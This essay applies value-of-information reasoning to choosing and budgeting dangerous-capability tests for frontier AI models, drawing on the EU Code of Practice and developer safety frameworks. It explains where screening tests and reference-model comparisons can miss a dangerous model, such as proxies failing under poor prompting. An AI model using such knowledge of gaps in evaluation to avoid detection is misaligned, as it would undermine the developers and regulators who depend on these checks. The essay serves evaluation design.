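There are two common ways to allow for price. An evaluator who can spend as much as the results justify should subtract each test's price from its value, and stop when no remaining test is worth more than its price. If the budget is fixed, money spent on one test is not available for others, so it makes more sense to compare tests by value divided by price.

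The two rules can disagree. At the start of the example they give:

| Test | Value minus price | Value divided by price |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| AI research | 0.42 | 5.6 |
| Biology | 0.32 | 7.4 |

The AI research test ranks first by net value, while the biology test ranks first by value per unit of cost. If there is enough money for both, the order hardly matters. It matters a great deal with a budget of 0.12, because an evaluator who starts with biology has only 0.07 left, which isn't enough for the AI research test. She can only repeat the biology test, and the two biology tests together are worth 0.412. The AI research test alone would have been worth 0.508 and cost less than the two biology tests.

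Dividing each test's value by its price works best when every test costs little compared with the budget. When some tests would use up much of the budget, the evaluator should compare the resulting plan with the best single test she can afford. If there are a few dozen tests and the budget covers only three or four, a computer can check every affordable combination.

Time is often the scarcer resource. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for adapting, debugging, running and analysing a test, for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Frequent testing can also leave less time for thorough testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened one of its intervals for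 comprehensive assessment from three months to six in 2024, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

### Tests run in parallel

Three tests of 20 working days each take twelve weeks if run one after another, but only four if separate teams run them at the same time. Running them at the same time means the evaluator has to choose all three before seeing any results.

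For separate decisions, the sum formula also works for a batch of tests if the predictive shift for each question is the square root of the variance that the whole batch removes. A cyber test and an AI research test have the two highest individual values, but together they remove only 0.595 of the variance of each question, so their joint value is 2 × √0.595 × 0.399, or 0.616. A cyber test and a biology test remove variance from different questions, so their joint value is the sum of their individual values, 0.876.

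Choosing the tests with the highest individual values is therefore a mistake. A better method is to start with the best single test, then keep adding the test that most increases the value of the batch. After the cyber test, adding the AI research test would increase the batch's value by 0.108, while adding the biology test would increase it by 0.368. This method can still miss tests that are useful only in combination. With 20 possible tests and room for five, there are 15,504 possible batches, few enough for a computer to value them all.

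An evaluator who runs tests in parallel can't use the results of one to choose the next, but in this example the loss is small. Running one test of each question in parallel is worth 0.983. If the evaluator runs the cyber and biology tests first and then chooses the third, the value rises to about 1.00. At $1 million per unit, the improvement is worth about $15,000, which would hardly justify four more weeks of delay.

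Waiting is more useful for avoiding unnecessary expense. Suppose the evaluator runs the AI research and biology tests together and then considers the cyber test, which costs 0.27. The cyber test is worth that much only if the AI research score is within about 0.15 of zero, which has a probability of 8%, so the evaluator saves the money in the other 92% of cases. A sensible compromise is to run a first batch of cheap tests of different questions and reserve the expensive ones for decisions that are still close.

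### Screening tests in current frameworks

Regulators and developers already use lighter tests to decide when to run more demanding ones. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of the Code is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life, which can be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. The results can lead to a broader or deeper assessment, and companies must in any case do a full one before they release the model on the market.

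Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar arrangement. Google fully assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it first looks at general benchmark scores and characteristics such as size and provenance. It may then run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google does another full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and it believes the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

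In effect, Google assumes that gains in dangerous capabilities usually come with gains in general ones. This is more plausible for successive versions of one model than for unrelated models. It is least plausible when a developer has trained the new version specifically for a field such as biology, because general scores might then barely change. The light tests of dangerous capabilities would help in that case, but Google says only that it may run them.

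OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, cites more frequent releases as a reason to use evaluations that can scale. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company runs a growing set of automated evaluations and continues its expert-led "deep dives". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the scalable tests measure proxies for risk. Low scores on some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a risk threshold, but high scores do not establish that it has. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence from expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to bring out dangerous behaviour, and from expensive evaluations by outside organisations.

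An invented example shows why this can make sense. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being over the cyber threshold, and that 98% of models over the threshold pass a proxy test, as do 50% of those below it. Failing the test lowers the chance to 2.6%, but passing raises it only to 57%. A normal belief with a fixed correlation can't represent this difference.

The same example shows how much the rule depends on getting the model to do its best. If poor prompting makes a fifth of the dangerous models fail the proxy, a model that fails still has a 21% chance of being dangerous. OpenAI recognises this problem and treats the result of a one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do.

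OpenAI followed roughly this sequence with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. After further evaluations, it concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began to require monitoring of all use of Astra with tools once it made the August 7 determination, without waiting for the later tests. Those tests could no longer affect the decision to start monitoring, but they could still affect whether to continue it and what safeguards the release would need.

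### Results from similar models

Evaluators can also save money by relying on an earlier model's results. Under the Code, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full assessment, and the company must know enough about how it works. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

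- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause this kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in the models' design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think it has risen.

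A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The benchmark condition is a claim about the correlation between B, the difference between the two models' benchmark scores, and D, the difference between their dangerous capabilities. Both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If B is zero, the best estimate of D is also zero, but D still has a variance of 1 minus the squared correlation. The chance that the new model is more than half a standard deviation more dangerous is then 20% if the correlation is 0.8, and about 5% if it is 0.95.

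Whether that is acceptable depends on how close the reference model was to the threshold. With a correlation of 0.8 and a reference model half a unit below the threshold, there is a 20% chance that the new model is over it. If the reference model was two units below, the chance is less than 1 in 2,000. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough for measurement error and missing information. The condition about design and behaviour should also exclude some of the worst surprises, although a company can't disclose a difference it doesn't know about.

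Errors could also build up if each new model served as the reference for the next. With an independent error at each step, the standard deviation of the total error would grow from 0.6 after one step to 1.3 after five. A direct test every few models would prevent this.

Anthropic instead uses similarity between models to decide when a new one needs its own risk analysis. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of a newly released model if it is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. For some risks, it also does this for models it uses only internally, if they could pose significantly greater risks. Within a report, it will probably analyse similar models together and justify each grouping. The rule for public releases assumes that models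 of similar general capability pose similar risks. If that assumption is wrong, the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models provide some protection.

### One field of research in place of several

Anthropic also uses one kind of capability as evidence about others. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research. It gives three reasons: current systems are probably strongest in that field, the field is easier to assess, and faster AI progress could quickly bring about the other dangers.

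This depends on assumptions about both averages and correlation. Suppose robotics research is expected to be one unit further below its threshold than AI research, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If an exact test puts AI research one unit below its threshold, the estimate for robotics is 1.8 units below, with a 0.1% chance that robotics is over its threshold. With a correlation of 0.3, that chance is 9%. A low score in the strongest field is reassuring about the other fields only if they are strongly correlated with it.

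No AI developer is publicly known to choose its evaluations with a knowledge gradient. The frameworks rely on judgement instead. OpenAI calls its conclusion about a threshold a holistic judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Their rules may still be good, but outsiders can't easily check them without knowing how well the cheap tests predict the results of the expensive ones.

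A developer could measure this by fully testing a random sample of the models or versions that its screening tests had cleared. If full assessments of 20 of them found none dangerous, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for a model that fails all 20 tasks. Few developers release enough models to get a much better estimate alone, so companies would have to pool their results.

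### Value of information in forecasts of AI risk

The closest work on ranking AI risk questions by their value comes from forecasting. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records). The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, given each possible answer.

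The institute scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change that forecast. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only eight forecasters, but the result suggests that the most popular questions may be far from the most informative. Like information gain, the score doesn't depend on any decision, so a question can rank highly even if no answer to it would change a government's policy.

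An earlier project by the institute suggests that a single result may do little to resolve disagreement about AI risk. It brought together people who were very worried about AI, whose average forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and sceptics, whose average was 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Where people disagree this much, an evaluator should check whether the choice of test depends on whose prior she uses.

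### From benchmark scores to estimated harm

A threshold on a capability scale doesn't show how much harm to expect above it, so some researchers try to connect benchmark scores to harm directly. For the pilot study in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario using results from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

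*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends this approach to nine kinds of attack. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they do. Human experts and language models acting as experts translate scores on Cybench and BountyBench into estimates of these quantities. A simulation then combines the estimates and their uncertainties.

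The basic calculation multiplies the number of groups by the attempts each makes per year, the success rate, and the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a higher benchmark score implies 15 attempts and a 3% success rate, the expected damage rises to $45 million. An evaluator could use the $25 million increase to decide whether safeguards are worth their cost. She could also calculate the value of a test from its effect on that decision, instead of choosing a loss weight by hand.

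Errors also multiply, so if each of the four quantities could be twice as large as estimated, the damage could be 16 times as large. If all nine models use the same benchmarks, a leaked or badly run benchmark would distort every estimate at once. Agreement among the nine would then be weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Who sets the loss weights

Currently, the developer mostly decides which risks are acceptable. Companies that sign the Code define their own measurable risk levels and acceptance criteria, and must justify them. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for release relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those from other companies' models.

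These rules don't give numerical weights, but a developer's decisions imply them. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. Adding safeguards at a 5% chance of danger, for example, would make sense only if missing a danger were at least 20 times as bad as adding the safeguards. Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

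A developer pays for the tests and safeguards, but other people would suffer much of the harm, so the developer may choose lower weights than the public would. Halving all three weights in the example lowers the cyber test's initial value from 0.508 to 0.254, which is less than its price. A regulator that wants more testing could set minimum weights or pay part of the cost.

Safety margins also affect the choice of test. Suppose the developer will add safeguards unless the estimate is at least one unit below the threshold. All three estimates start at the threshold, so without testing the developer would add every safeguard. The cyber test's value falls from 0.508 to 0.034 and the biology test's from 0.368 to 0.065, so the biology test now ranks first. Its predictive shift is larger, so it is more likely to lower an estimate enough to change a decision. If the developer would accept a smaller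 margin when uncertainty is lower, as the Code's approach suggests, the tests are worth more than calculated here.

### Rare and severe outcomes

Linear losses describe catastrophes poorly. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A model three units over a threshold might make such an incident possible when a model one unit over would not, yet under linear losses it is only three times as bad.

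If harm grows exponentially with capability, most of the expected harm can come from unlikely cases. Suppose the belief about a capability θ is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and harm is proportional to e^(2θ). The capability has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2, and those cases account for half of the expected harm. The evaluator has little evidence about this part of the distribution, and a normal curve may describe it badly.

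Even a small change in a small probability can make a test valuable. Suppose a developer estimates that a model has a 0.1% chance of enabling a $1 billion incident, and safeguards that would prevent it cost $1.5 million. The expected loss without safeguards is $1 million, so the developer leaves them out. A test has a one-third chance of raising the estimate to 0.2%, and otherwise lowers it to 0.05%. After the worse result, safeguards would save an average of $500,000 after their cost, so the test is worth a third of that, about $167,000.

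If the correct probabilities are all ten times higher than these, or all ten times lower, neither result would change the decision, so the test is worth nothing. But nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 1% or 0.01% for an event that has never happened.

The evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation with a wide range of probabilities and loss weights. With the prices above and the net-value rule, AI research remains the best first test until mistakes about biology count roughly 1.27 times as much as other mistakes. Few people could defend a weight that precisely, so running both tests would be reasonable here.
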